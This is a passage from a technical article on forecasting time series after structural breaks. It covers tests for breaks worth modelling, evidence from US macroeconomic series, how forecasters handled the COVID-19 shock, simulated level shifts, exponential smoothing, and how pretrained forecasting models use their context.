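| Post-break window, estimated date | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
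| Optimal weights, true date and size | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Optimal weights, estimated date and size | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Robust weights, any date | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Robust weights, break known to be in the last quarter | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Average over windows | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

For a shift of 1σ, the post-break window cuts the error by 37% if the forecaster knows the date of the break and by 16% if the date has to be estimated. For a shift of 0.5σ, estimating the date makes the forecast worse than ignoring the break. The robust weights are safer for small shifts, but they lose most of the possible gain for a shift of 2σ, which is easy to detect. Even rough knowledge of the date is valuable, since a manager who remembers only that a big customer left some time in the spring has information that may not show up in the sales figures for weeks.

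Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, found a similar threshold. In their simulations, also with 100 observations, averaging forecasts across estimation windows did better than using only the data after an estimated break date for shifts of up to 0.75σ, but worse for a shift of one σ.

In tests on economic data, the post-break window has mostly done worse than using all the data. Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth from 1994 to 2009 in nine industrial countries, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Averaged equally over the countries, the post-break window's MSFE one quarter ahead was 19% higher than that of a model using all the data, while the robust weights' MSFE was 8.5% lower. A year ahead, the post-break window's MSFE was 7% higher and the robust weights' less than 1% lower. But between 2001 and 2006, the robust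 weights' year-ahead MSFE was 10% higher than with all the data.

Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 stock index futures. Averaging over windows reduced the root mean squared error by 3.2% compared with using only the data after the last detected break. Fitting a model to all the data reduced it by 3.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from ignoring the detected breaks. The break-based forecasts were not significantly better than any alternative for any of the 20 series. Breaks are hard to detect in stock returns because any shift in the average return is tiny compared with the weekly noise.

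### A test of whether the forecast will improve

The null hypothesis in Boot and Pick's test is a break just too small to be worth modelling, whereas in a standard break test it is no break.

If the break date is known, the standard test and Boot and Pick's test can use the same statistic. For a shift in a mean, it is the squared ratio of the estimated shift to its standard error. If there is no break, this statistic exceeds 3.84 5% of the time, which gives the standard test's critical value. If the true shift is exactly at the threshold of one standard error, it exceeds 7.00 5% of the time, so Boot and Pick use 7.00 as their critical value. With 100 observations before the break and 20 after, an estimated shift is significant above 0.48σ in the standard test and above 0.65σ in theirs.

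In a regression, their statistic measures how much the break changes the forecast rather than the coefficients. Suppose a shop predicts its sales from its advertising spending, and the effect of advertising has halved. If the shop plans no advertising next month, the break does not affect next month's forecast.

A break must be larger to be worth modelling when its date is unknown, because the forecaster will sometimes cut the data in the wrong place. Boot and Pick found this higher threshold by simulation, for a search that excludes the first and last 15% of the sample. In standard errors of the shift, calculated as if the date were known, the threshold is 2.99 for a break 15% of the way through the sample, 1.95 for one in the middle and 1.18 for one 85% of the way through. For a shift in the mean of a 120-month series, their figures work out as follows.

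| Break after | Worth modelling, date known | Worth modelling, date estimated | Estimated shift that the sup-F type of test reports | Estimated shift that Boot and Pick's test reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | 0.26σ | 0.76σ | 0.76σ | 1.24σ |
| Month 60 | 0.18σ | 0.36σ | 0.54σ | 0.75σ |
| Month 102 | 0.26σ | 0.30σ | 0.76σ | 0.86σ |

An early break has to be large to be worth modelling, because ignoring it does little harm. Only 15% of the data come from the old regime, so they bias the average by only 15% of the shift. The search also can't place the break before month 18, so when it misdates an early break, the date tends to be too late and good data are discarded. When it misdates a late break, the date tends to be too early, which leaves a few old observations in the window, and these can help.

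In the last row, a real shift of 0.5σ is worth modelling, but both tests will usually leave it out because they require good evidence of a break. In Boot and Pick's simulations with 120 observations and no autocorrelation, their test reported breaks two standard errors above the threshold in only 43% to 53% of series. With an autocorrelation coefficient of 0.9, it reported as few as 9% of them, depending on the date of the break. A forecaster who wants only the smallest average error, and doesn't mind some false breaks, could reasonably use a less strict significance level than 5%.

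### The 130 series

James Stock and Mark Watson found in 1996 that breaks are common in US economic data but do not make forecasts much worse. Boot and Pick use 130 monthly US series from FRED-MD, a public database. The series cover output, employment, consumption, orders, money and credit, interest and exchange rates, prices and the stock market.

They forecast each series one month ahead, from July 1970 to October 2015, using autoregressive models that predict a value from either the previous value or the previous six. Each forecast used only the previous 120 months. They tested each 120-month window for one break in the intercept, the constant term that sets the average level, and kept the other coefficients fixed. The 130 series and 544 forecast dates give about 70,000 windows.

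| Model | Windows with a break, standard test | Windows with a break, Boot and Pick's test |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 21.9% | 10.2% |
| Last six values | 11.4% | 3.7% |

Their test detected about half as many breaks as the standard test in the simpler model and a third as many in the model with six past values. Both tests detected far fewer breaks in the larger model. Some apparent shifts in the mean in the simpler model are probably slow movements that the extra past values can describe, as with the autocorrelated temperature records.

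Boot and Pick's test detected a break in up to 70% of the windows for some series on the labour market and on consumption and orders, but in hardly any for prices and the stock market. The two tests roughly agreed on how common breaks were after the financial crisis of 2008–09. From 2010, the share of series with a break that matters for forecasting fell sharply, while the standard test continued to detect many. As a break ages, it moves towards the start of the 120-month window, so more of the data come from after the break and the earlier data do less harm.

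Boot and Pick then used each test to decide which data to forecast from. If the test detected a break, they used only the data after it, and otherwise the full 120 months. The figures below are MSFEs relative to those of forecasts based on the standard test, for windows in which at least one test detected a break.

| Series | Model with last value | Model with last six values |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.948 | 0.929 |
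| Output and income | 0.972 | 0.949 |
| Labour market | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Consumption and orders | 0.978 | 0.956 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.878 | 0.851 |
| Prices | 0.973 | 0.921 |

Their test reduced the MSFE by 5.2% in the simpler model and 7.1% in the larger one, counting only windows in which a test reported a break. If errors are of similar size in the other windows, the reduction over all forecasts is only about 1%. Mixing the post-break and full-window forecasts with the weights based on ζ gave almost the same reductions, 5.2% and 6.5%, because the test reports only large breaks, and for those nearly all the weight goes to the post-break forecast. Mixing improved the standard test's forecasts by less than 2%.

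All of these figures compare two ways of deciding when to act on a break, but none compares either with never acting on one. Most of the gain presumably comes from windows in which only the standard test reported a break and using the full 120 months gave a better forecast. That supports ignoring small breaks, but it doesn't show how much modelling large ones improves forecasts.

The gain is also smaller with more data. Boot and Pick (2019) repeated the exercise with 240-month windows in *Online appendix to “Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?”*. The proportions of breaks were similar, but their test's advantage fell to 1.4% in the simpler model and 2.8% in the larger one. For money and credit, the simpler model's forecasts became 3% worse.

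The appendix also suggests that how the forecaster uses a detected break matters at least as much as the test. Boot and Pick tried a method by Inoue, Jin and Rossi that chooses the window length to minimise the expected error after a test detects a break, instead of starting the window at the break. With the standard test and the simpler model, this reduced the MSFE by 8.4% relative to the standard test with a post-break window, a larger gain than changing the test gave. With Boot and Pick's test, the reduction was 10.2%.

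### Models that expect more breaks

Other methods use what happened at earlier breaks to make up for the lack of data after the latest one. In *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (2011), Bauwens, Koop and colleagues compared several of these methods on 39 quarterly and 21 monthly series from 1959 to 2011.

In the first type of model, the coefficients of every regime are drawn from one common distribution, which is estimated from all the regimes so far. As a simplified example, suppose that growth averaged 10 a day across earlier regimes, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the noise in the series is 50 a day. If the first ten days of a new regime give a slope of 2, with a standard error of 5.5, weighting it against the earlier regimes by precision gives a growth rate of 8.2. If 60 days give the same slope, the standard error is 0.37 and the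 combined estimate is 2.1. The estimate moves from the earlier average towards the new slope as data accumulate, with no fixed rule for when to switch.

The second type centres each new regime on the one before it, which suits a series that drifts from regime to regime, while the first type suits a series that returns to earlier conditions. Both can allow for another break during the forecast period, as Prophet does by simulating future slope changes. Unlike Prophet, they can also let the size of the noise change between regimes.

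Bauwens and colleagues found breaks in most of the series and judged them important for forecasting in the vast majority. Models with breaks generally gave better single-value forecasts, measured by root mean squared error, but models without breaks often did better when the score covered the whole range of outcomes each model predicted. Formal break models forecast best for many series, and a simple rolling window, which always uses the same number of recent observations, forecast best for many others.

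This looks more favourable to modelling breaks than Boot and Pick's results, but the two studies tested different things. Boot and Pick searched for breaks in ten years of data at a time, which excludes most old regimes without any test, so even their full-window forecast is a rolling-window forecast. A model that uses all the data since 1959 spans many more breaks, and ignoring them can harm its forecasts more.

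### From levels to slopes and seasons

Most of this evidence concerns shifts in level and forecasts one step ahead. It also applies to some slope changes, because economists usually convert series such as output and prices into growth rates before modelling them. A shift in the average monthly growth rate is a slope change in the original series.

For a series whose monthly changes have independent noise, the forecast h months ahead is the latest value plus h times the average change. Any error in the average change is multiplied by h, whether it comes from using old data or too little data. The size at which a break is worth modelling is therefore the same at every horizon, but a wrong decision adds more forecast error at longer horizons. The example here again has 100 observations before a suspected break at a known date and 20 after it, with noise σ in each monthly change.

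| Months ahead | No shift, but the forecaster drops the old data | Shift of 0.5σ, but the forecaster keeps the old data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MSFE 4% higher | MSFE 13% higher |
| 30 | MSFE 100% higher | MSFE 158% higher |

Boot and Pick's 1% gain one month ahead may therefore greatly understate how much a better test would improve a forecast several years ahead. They didn't test longer horizons. The GDP study tested horizons of up to a year, but the advantage of the robust weights shrank as the horizon grew. Its growth forecasts came from a regression on interest rates, and that regression could itself change in the meantime.

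If a series instead returns to its trend line after each disturbance, as the bakery's sales do, its slope is easier to estimate from a long segment and very hard from a short one, as the table with 10, 20 and 60 observations shows. The studies in this section hardly cover such series, although Prophet and Silverkite model their data this way.

None of the studies measured when a new seasonal pattern is worth modelling. US agencies remove the seasonal pattern from most official series before publishing them. If each season has its own average, the rule from the start of this section still applies, with n1 and n2 as the number of times the season occurred before and after the break. A shop that started trading on Sundays 50 days before the end of a 250-day record has about 28 Sundays before the change and 7 after it. The change in the Sunday average is worth modelling if it exceeds 0.42σ, which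 is 21 items when σ is 50. The real change was 120 items. For a yearly pattern in monthly data, with three Decembers before the break and one after, the change in the December average has to exceed 1.15σ. Fourier terms can lower this threshold by sharing information between neighbouring months. As with shifts in level, a forecaster who has to estimate the date would need a larger change, but how much larger has not yet been worked out for seasonal patterns.

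## COVID-19: a break with almost no data after it

Boot and Pick's tests look for a break only where at least 15% of the data follow it. In spring 2020, forecasters had one or two months of data after the largest break many series had ever had, and some, such as electricity companies, needed a new forecast every day. They knew the date of the break, which usually has to be estimated, but not how long the disruption would last. The level, slope and seasonal pattern could also all have changed at once.

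### One new point fits every explanation

Suppose a monthly series falls abruptly in April 2020, the last month of data. Forecasters can describe the fall with any of several regressors. The table shows their values for an event that begins in April.

| Explanation | March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier: one odd month | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
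| Temporary change: fades by 30% a month | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Level shift: lasts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope change: keeps growing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Seasonal outlier: returns every April | 0 | 1 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 1 |

The five regressors are identical through April 2020, so no test on data up to that month can choose between them. Their forecasts differ from May on. If April was 10 below normal, the forecast for May is normal with an additive outlier, 7 below with a temporary change, 10 below with a level shift and 20 below with a slope change. With a seasonal outlier, May is slightly above normal and the drop recurs in April 2021.

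US air travel shows how large the differences can be. The seasonally adjusted figures come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Airlines Carried 14% More Passengers in April than in March* (2021). From January 2018 to February 2020, passenger numbers grew by about 0.26 million a month, and a straight line fits them with a typical error of 0.45 million. Airlines carried 78.8 million passengers in February 2020, 37.6 million in March and 3.0 million in April. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (2020), the previous low in records going back to 1974 was 14.6 million, in February 1975.

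March passenger numbers were 42 million below the old trend line, and April's were 77 million below it. The second error was larger mainly because travel had collapsed only partway through March. Castle and colleagues' rule would still classify the growing errors as a slope change. A hinge term that starts in February fits the two months well but forecasts −37 million passengers for May. A forecaster could correct for the partial month using news reports, which the detection rule does not use.

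By July, the four months of data from April onwards showed a recovery. The next table compares forecasts made from data up to April and up to July, in millions of passengers. The level-shift forecast holds the gap from the old trend at its latest value. The new-slope forecast from July extends a line through the April to July data. The temporary-change forecast shrinks the gap by 8% a month, the average rate at which it shrank from April to July.

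| Explanation | December 2020, from April data | December 2020, from July data | April 2021, from July data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, old trend resumes | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| Level shift | 5.1 | 22.5 | 23.6 |
| New slope | below zero | 52.4 | 77.3 |
| Temporary change | – | 43.3 | 55.5 |
| Actual | 31.1 | 31.1 | 47.2 |

Even with three more months of data, the July forecasts for April 2021 still range from 24 to 83 million passengers. The forecast that treated the break as a level shift was closest for December, and the one that treated it as a temporary change was closest for April, but each was off by more than 8 million. The recovery nearly stopped between October and February, and then passenger numbers jumped by 30% in March 2021, changes that no explanation of the first break could have predicted.

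These calculations also overstate how well a forecaster could have done at the time, because the adjusted figures date from 2021. In August 2020, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics announced in *May 2020 U.S. Airline Traffic Data* (2020) that it was withholding its seasonally adjusted numbers and its estimates for June and July. Those estimates were forecasts based on earlier trends and did not account for the virus.

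### Outliers in seasonal adjustment

Most statistical offices had to keep publishing monthly and quarterly figures. They usually adjust these figures for seasonality by estimating the normal effect of each month or quarter and removing it. A shock can distort those estimates for every year in the record.

Suppose a restaurant serves 1,000 meals every month from 2016 to 2020, except April 2020, when it serves 200. The simplest method estimates April's seasonal effect by subtracting the average month from the average April. The average April is 840 and the average month is 987, so April appears to be 147 below normal. Seasonal adjustment then adds 147 to every April. This raises April 2019 to 1,147, a false peak, and April 2020 to 347, which understates the collapse. The forecast for April 2021 is 840, even if the restaurant is back to normal.

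Including an additive-outlier regressor for April 2020 prevents this. The regressor accounts for the fall of 800 meals, so the estimated seasonal effects are zero. The office then puts the fall back into the adjusted series, which still shows 200 meals in April 2020 and 1,000 in every other month.

New Zealand's statistics office faced this problem in the June quarter of 2020. According to Scoop's *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*, its standard software assigned too much of the unusual value to the trend and seasonal components. The office used additive outliers to avoid large revisions to its historical figures.

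Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, had recommended this approach in its *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* on 26 March 2020, before most data on the lockdowns existed. It told national offices to model the crisis period at least as an additive outlier. When more data arrived, they were to compare that choice with a temporary change and a level shift, and reclassify if necessary. An office that already expected a lasting effect could start with a level shift. Eurostat advised against a seasonal outlier because it would imply an outbreak of similar size at the same time every year.

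An office that starts with an additive outlier assumes that the underlying trend has not changed. Its published trend therefore stays high until the office drops that assumption, which can then revise past figures and move the apparent date of the turning point. Eurostat told offices to warn users that revisions might be significant for many quarters. It accepted automatic outlier detection but preferred that statisticians combine statistical tests with economic information.

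Eurostat also warned about values close to zero. If a month normally has 5 million more airline passengers than average and only 3 million people fly, subtracting the seasonal effect gives −2 million. In such cases, it suggested switching to another form of adjustment. A multiplicative adjustment, for example, divides by the seasonal effect, so it cannot turn a positive number negative.

### Prophet: lockdowns as holidays

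*Handling Shocks*, a page of the Prophet software's documentation, uses daily pedestrian counts from a sensor in central Melbourne, where lockdowns began in March 2020, July 2020, February 2021 and May 2021. With Prophet's default settings, the trend follows the falls in the counts and the rebounds after them, and the forecast for 2022 is too optimistic.

The documentation suggests entering each lockdown as a holiday that never recurs. Prophet gives each day of a holiday its own effect, so the four lockdowns, which total 208 days, add 208 effects. These act like a string of additive outliers, so the lockdown days have almost no influence on the trend, and the forecast becomes more moderate.

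This approach assumes that the days between lockdowns were normal. The documentation also includes a model meant to give recent behaviour more weight, with 15 candidate changepoints between February 2020 and April 2021 and τ raised from 0.05 to 1. The forecast trend hardly changes, but the uncertainty range becomes much wider, as in the earlier example with a looser prior.

The documentation uses the conditional seasonality described earlier to fit one weekly pattern before 21 March 2020 and another afterwards. The busiest day moves from Friday to Saturday, possibly because people working from home went out less on Friday evenings. Up to the end of the fourth lockdown, the new pattern is based on 239 days outside lockdown, or about 34 weeks. That is enough for a weekly cycle, but a separate yearly pattern would have needed far more data.

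Prophet's documentation also mentions measures of lockdown strictness as possible regressors. These help only if the forecaster can predict the strictness, which in 2020 was about as hard as predicting the number of pedestrians.

### A burst of volatility

A few extreme months could also change every coefficient in economists' models. Many economists forecast with a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several variables from recent values of all of them. The US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, about a hundred times its typical monthly change. Least squares estimation squares the errors, so it gives a month like that enormous weight.

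Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, proposed treating these months as ordinary economics with unusually large shocks:

y(t) = C + B_1·y(t−1) + … + B_p·y(t−p) + s(t)·ε(t)

Here y(t) is the list of variables in month t, C and the B's are coefficients, and ε(t) is a shock of the usual size. The factor s(t) is 1 until February 2020, takes a separate value in each of March, April and May, and then falls back towards 1. Dividing the whole equation by s(t) gives a model whose shocks all have the usual size, and any standard method can estimate it. Each month then has weight 1/s(t)² in the estimates.

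"How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020" fits a vector autoregression to monthly US data from December 1988 to May 2020. It estimates that the standard deviation of shocks was about 17, 70 and 20 times its normal level in March, April and May 2020, so April counts about 1/4,900 (1/70²) as much as a normal month. Giving the three months full weight made the model's estimated responses to a shock explosive. Dropping them gave almost the same responses as the paper's method.

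Dropping the pandemic months made a large difference to the uncertainty ranges, however. Lenza and Primiceri concluded that it "vastly underestimates uncertainty", because a model estimated up to February 2020 assumes that future shocks will be as small as those before the pandemic. They expected the excess of s(t) over 1 to shrink by about 20% a month, which would take s(t) from 20 in May 2020 to about 5 in December and 2.3 in May 2021. Their data ended in May 2020, so this rate of decay was an assumption.

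Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, argued for leaving the pandemic months out when estimating the model. They had published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021 with a model of 11 US series, whose coefficients they estimated from data up to January 2020. They made the forecasts in real time, so the forecasts could not have benefited from hindsight.

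The first forecasts were too optimistic. At the end of April, the model forecast that second-quarter GDP would fall by 2.8% and that unemployment would average 5.2%. GDP fell by 9.4%, and unemployment averaged 13.1%. A month later, with April's data included, the forecasts were too pessimistic. Because past shocks had faded slowly, the model forecast that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, but GDP had recovered to its pre-pandemic level by then. Professional forecasters, who could use judgement about why the economy had stopped, expected a much faster recovery and were far more accurate.

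From July 2020, the model's forecasts were about as good as the professionals'. In January 2021, Schorfheide and Song compared four treatments of the pandemic data: using everything, stopping in January 2020, dropping only March to June 2020, and scaling the shocks as Lenza and Primiceri proposed. The central forecasts were similar, although scaling gave a slightly higher and more accurate forecast of GDP. But the estimated scaling factor fell too slowly, which made the forecast ranges much wider, and Schorfheide and Song considered them unreasonable. They recommended dropping March to June 2020 and keeping all later data.

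Schorfheide and Song's own results support part of Lenza and Primiceri's case. In July 2020, unemployment fell faster than forecast, to below the model's 90% range, so the ranges from the pre-pandemic estimates were probably too narrow then. By 2021 the scaled ranges were too wide. Schorfheide and Song judged the methods from charts of 17 months of forecasts, too few to measure accurately how often outcomes fell inside the ranges. In the published version of their paper, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), Lenza and Primiceri wrote only that dropping the pandemic months "may underestimate uncertainty".

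Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2024) use a model that allows both lasting changes in volatility and changes that affect a single period. A huge shock can therefore occur without widening the forecast ranges for years, and the user doesn't have to identify the unusual months in advance. In historical forecasts, the model did at least as well as a standard one in which all changes in volatility persist.

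### When weekdays looked like Saturdays

The clearest measurements of a seasonal change come from French electricity demand. After lockdown began in March 2020, total demand fell and Tuesday's hourly demand pattern came to resemble Saturday's. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested how well different models forecast demand during this period.

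Their standard model has a separate equation for each half-hour of the day. It adds up the effects of the weekday, the time of year, temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. They estimated it on data from 2012 to August 2019, so it reflected, for example, how much demand normally rises from Sunday to Monday. During the lockdown that rise was much smaller, so the model kept forecasting too much demand.

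Obst and colleagues adapted the model by keeping the estimated curves and multiplying each by a factor that a Kalman filter updates after every observation. The more uncertain the factors are, the larger the share of the latest forecast error the filter corrects for. In a simplified case with one factor, a noise variance of 1 and an input of 1, that share is about 1% if the factor's variance is 0.01 and 50% if it is 1. They raised the uncertainty sharply on the first day of the lockdown, so that the model adapted quickly to the new data and then made smaller adjustments.

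The figures are mean absolute percentage errors.

| Model | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no adaptation | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

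The filter with a break removed about 60% of the increase in error that the lockdown caused in the first month, and almost 90% in the following weeks. Giving the filter the date of the break made a large difference in the first month. A search with the settings LinkedIn used for Washington's bicycle data would have allowed no new seasonal pattern for a year.

The Saturday model was worse on its own than the standard model, but including it in the combination reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. It forecast too little demand while the other models forecast too much. It no longer helped after mid-April.

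Obst and colleagues also used Italian data to make up for the missing French data. Italy had locked down a week before France, so they measured how the coefficients of an Italian model changed and applied the same changes, scaled for size, to the French one. On the first two days of the French lockdown, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the standard model and 2,674 for the filter with a break. The Italian adjustment soon made the forecasts worse, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From mid-April its error was 6.09%, almost twice that of the standard model. They ran all these tests after the event and used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in live use would have been somewhat larger.

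### Looking back from 2026

Many series eventually returned to their old level, so the change was not a permanent level shift, but the disruption often lasted longer than an outlier would. US airlines, for example, did not pass their 2019 passenger total until 2023. *COVID19 and Seasonal Adjustment*, an early note, concluded that the crisis had caused a structural increase in weekly US claims for unemployment benefit, but by spring 2022 claims were back to about their 2019 level.

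Norwegian household consumption fell by almost 20% in the first half of 2020 and was back on its earlier path by the second quarter of 2022. *Getting Back on Track* (Boug, Hungnes and Kurita, 2024) uses these data to compare two ways of treating the nine unusual quarters. With additive outliers, the model replaces the unusual values with its own predictions. With innovational outliers, a shock enters the model's equation and then fades at a rate estimated from past data.

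Suppose a series normally stands at 100, 80% of any deviation carries over to the next period, and the last value is 80. If the drop is treated as an additive outlier, none of it carries over and the next forecast is 100, which is right if shops reopen and customers come straight back. Treating it as an innovational outlier gives 84, which is right if people have lost their jobs and recover slowly.

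The next table shows root mean squared errors for forecasts up to the second quarter of 2024, roughly in per cent of consumption.

| Last quarter of data | Additive outliers | Innovational outliers | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022, still unusual | 5.5% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| Second quarter of 2022, normal | 4.9% | 9.6% | 8.3% |

Additive outliers roughly halved the error once the data included one normal quarter, but before that they were barely better than no correction. Boug and colleagues explain that the normal quarter improves the estimates of how unusual the earlier quarters were. However, this is a single series that did return to its old path, and they knew from later data which quarters to call unusual. A forecaster in 2020 could not have known that there would be nine such quarters. Consumption, income and wealth have also grown more slowly since the pandemic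 than before it, so the temporary fall hid a change in slope.

In other fields the old models were less useful. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) describes models trained on pre-pandemic data and tested on 2022. Before the pandemic, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had beaten the other machine-learning methods. On the later data, no single model was best. The researchers could not train a seasonal ARIMA model on the previous year, as is usual, because that year was part of the pandemic. They had only one year of later data and recommended retraining as soon as more was available.

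By December 2026, a daily or monthly series has almost five yearly cycles of data from January 2022 onwards, so a forecaster can estimate weekly and yearly patterns from data after the break alone. Models of recessions and recoveries still need decades of data, and for them the pandemic remains a problem, now in the middle of the record instead of at its end.

Lenza and Primiceri's model uses 13 months of past values, so a forecaster who deletes March to June 2020 also loses the next 13 months, because each of them needs at least one deleted value as an input. Schorfheide and Song avoid this by marking the deleted months as missing and having the model estimate what the values would have been. ARIMA_PLUS also fills the blanked period, but it shifts the older data as well.

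Katz (2026), in *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets*, reports that the pandemic pushed tourism forecasters towards scenarios and explicit judgement. A scenario forecast sets out the path under each explanation, as the airline table does, without assuming that any one of them is right. Katz also warns that bookings can fall when hosts withdraw rooms as well as when guests stay at home. A model fitted only to bookings can't distinguish these causes, which may last for different lengths of time.

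A method that reacts strongly to every surprise can look excellent or terrible depending on whether the test period includes April 2020. Schorfheide and Song therefore advise judging the first months of the pandemic separately, since later months are likely to be a better guide to how well a method will forecast in future.

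## Planted breaks: how forecasters without break detection respond

Nobody can observe what air travel or consumption would have been without the pandemic. In a simulation, researchers can generate the same series with and without a break, so any difference in a method's error is due to the break. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) does this with three methods that do not detect changepoints.

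### The same series with and without a break

Sprangers and colleagues simulated 300 monthly series of 144 observations, then generated each series again with one level shift three times the size of the series' typical standard deviation. The two versions are identical up to the break. Each method forecast the last 18 months of both versions, and the researchers repeated the test on five sets of series.

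Seasonal naive repeats the value from 12 months earlier, AutoETS is an automatic version of exponential smoothing, and NHITS is a neural network. Without a break, their scaled errors are 1.012, 0.807 and 0.716, where 1 is the average error of seasonal naive on past data. The table shows how much the break adds to these errors.

| Position of the break | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
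| 72 months before the forecast | 0 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| 36 months before | 0 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| 18 months before | 0 | 0.078 | 0.334 |
| 6 months before | 1.140 | 0.150 | 1.393 |
| 1 month before | 1.620 | 1.441 | 1.903 |
| 6 months into the forecast | 1.140 | 1.280 | 1.333 |

Seasonal naive uses only the last 12 months, so an older break does not affect its forecasts. If the break is six months old, 12 of the 18 forecasts repeat a value from the old level, and if it is one month old, 17 do. The two increases, 1.140 and 1.620, are in almost exactly the same ratio as 12 to 17.

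No method can foresee a break that happens during the forecast period, so the last row shows the error added by missing the shift in 12 of the 18 months. Missing it in all 18 would add 1.5 times as much error, or 1.92 for AutoETS and 2.00 for NHITS. A month after the break, the added error for AutoETS is still 75% of this maximum, but after six months it is only 8%. For NHITS, the figures are 95% and 70%.

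NHITS uses only the last 18 months, so it hardly reacts to breaks 36 or 72 months back. It forecasts poorly after a break inside that window, probably because it had few or no training examples of what follows one. Its figure for a break 18 months back is unreliable, with a standard error of 0.229. NHITS is the most accurate method without a break, but with a six-month-old break its total error is 2.11, against 0.96 for AutoETS.

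The test includes no method that detects breaks, so it doesn't show that detection is unnecessary. A shift of three standard deviations is also easy to detect.

### How smoothing absorbs a level shift

Simple exponential smoothing keeps one number, the current level, and corrects it after every observation:

new level = old level + α·(observation − old level)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the forecast is the latest level. Suppose the bakery's sales drop from 1,000 to 700 and α is 0.3. The first forecast after the drop is 300 too high, so the level falls by 90 to 910. The next error is 210, and the level falls by 63 to 847. The level closes 30% of the remaining gap each day, even though the method has no step that detects a break.

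The next table leaves noise out of the gap and shows its effect separately, for noise with a standard deviation of 50 loaves.

| Weight α | Gap after 1 day | After 6 days | After 14 days | Typical error in the level from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 270 | 159 | 69 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 210 | 35 | 2 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 5 | 0 | 29 |

A larger α closes the gap sooner but makes every forecast noisier, even when nothing has changed. A forecaster who knows the date of the drop can do better by averaging the days since. After six days, that average has a typical error of 20 loaves, compared with 41 for smoothing with α = 0.3, counting both the gap and the noise. The average keeps improving after that, while the error from smoothing never falls below 21.

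Software usually chooses the α that would have given the smallest errors on past data. Suppose the bakery has 126 days of sales, at a constant level until the drop. If sales dropped yesterday, the best α is zero, because no α could have prevented yesterday's error and a small α suits all the earlier days. If they dropped six days ago, the best α is about 0.4, because a larger α would have reduced the errors on the five days that followed. The forecast is then within 14 loaves of the new level.

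This is probably why AutoETS recovers so much between one month and six. It would also explain the lasting increase in error of about 0.07 for old breaks. A single large shift in the history keeps α high, so forecasts stay unnecessarily noisy long after the model has adjusted to the shift.

### Changes of slope and season

Double exponential smoothing, which ARIMA_PLUS uses to find spikes, can also follow a change of slope. In the earlier example, where growth falls from 10 to 4 a day and the noise is 50, suppose the smoothing adds 30% of each forecast error to its level and 3% to its slope. The table compares its typical errors 30 days ahead with those of a new line fitted only to the days since the change.

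| Days since the change | Double exponential smoothing | New line, date known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 190 |
| 20 | 86 | 77 |
| 50 | 84 | 28 |

Smoothing does better for the first two weeks or so, then stops improving. Even if growth had never changed, its error would be about 84, while a line through all 250 days would be off by about 7. Smaller corrections would reduce the noise but slow the response. So detecting a break helps more with slope changes than with level shifts, at least for forecasts well beyond the next few days.

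Seasonal smoothing updates the effect of each weekday once a week. If the shop that began Sunday trading uses a weight of 0.3, the error falls from 120 items to 10 after seven Sundays, while Prophet's fixed weekly pattern would still be 96 items too low. A yearly pattern gets only one update a year, so with the same weight a third of the error remains after three years.

These are calculations, and experiments to compare them with are hard to find. Sprangers and colleagues' software can also plant changes in trend and variance, but they tested only the level shift. There seems to be no published test of how a pretrained forecasting model responds to a planted, abrupt change in slope or seasonality.

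### Pretrained models and their context

A pretrained forecasting model has learned from a very large number of other series. It forecasts a new series from recent values, called the context, without any fitting. Most of these models are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models.

Attention, the central operation in a transformer, is a weighted average of the past. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares it with a vector autoregression, in which each lag has a fixed coefficient. In attention, the weights depend on the values in the context, so they can change after a break even though the model's parameters do not.

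A much simplified example shows why the length of the context matters. Suppose the context contains 44 days with sales of 1,000 loaves, followed by six recent days at 700, and attention gives each recent day 20 times the weight of an older one. The weighted average is 780. With 244 older days, it is 901, because their small weights add up. If the ratio is 1,000 instead of 20, the averages are 702 and 712, so a long context does little harm. Training determines the ratio, and the user can't set it.

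The user can shorten the context, which means choosing a post-break window. A context of six days of sales would exclude the old level, but it wouldn't cover even one weekly cycle.

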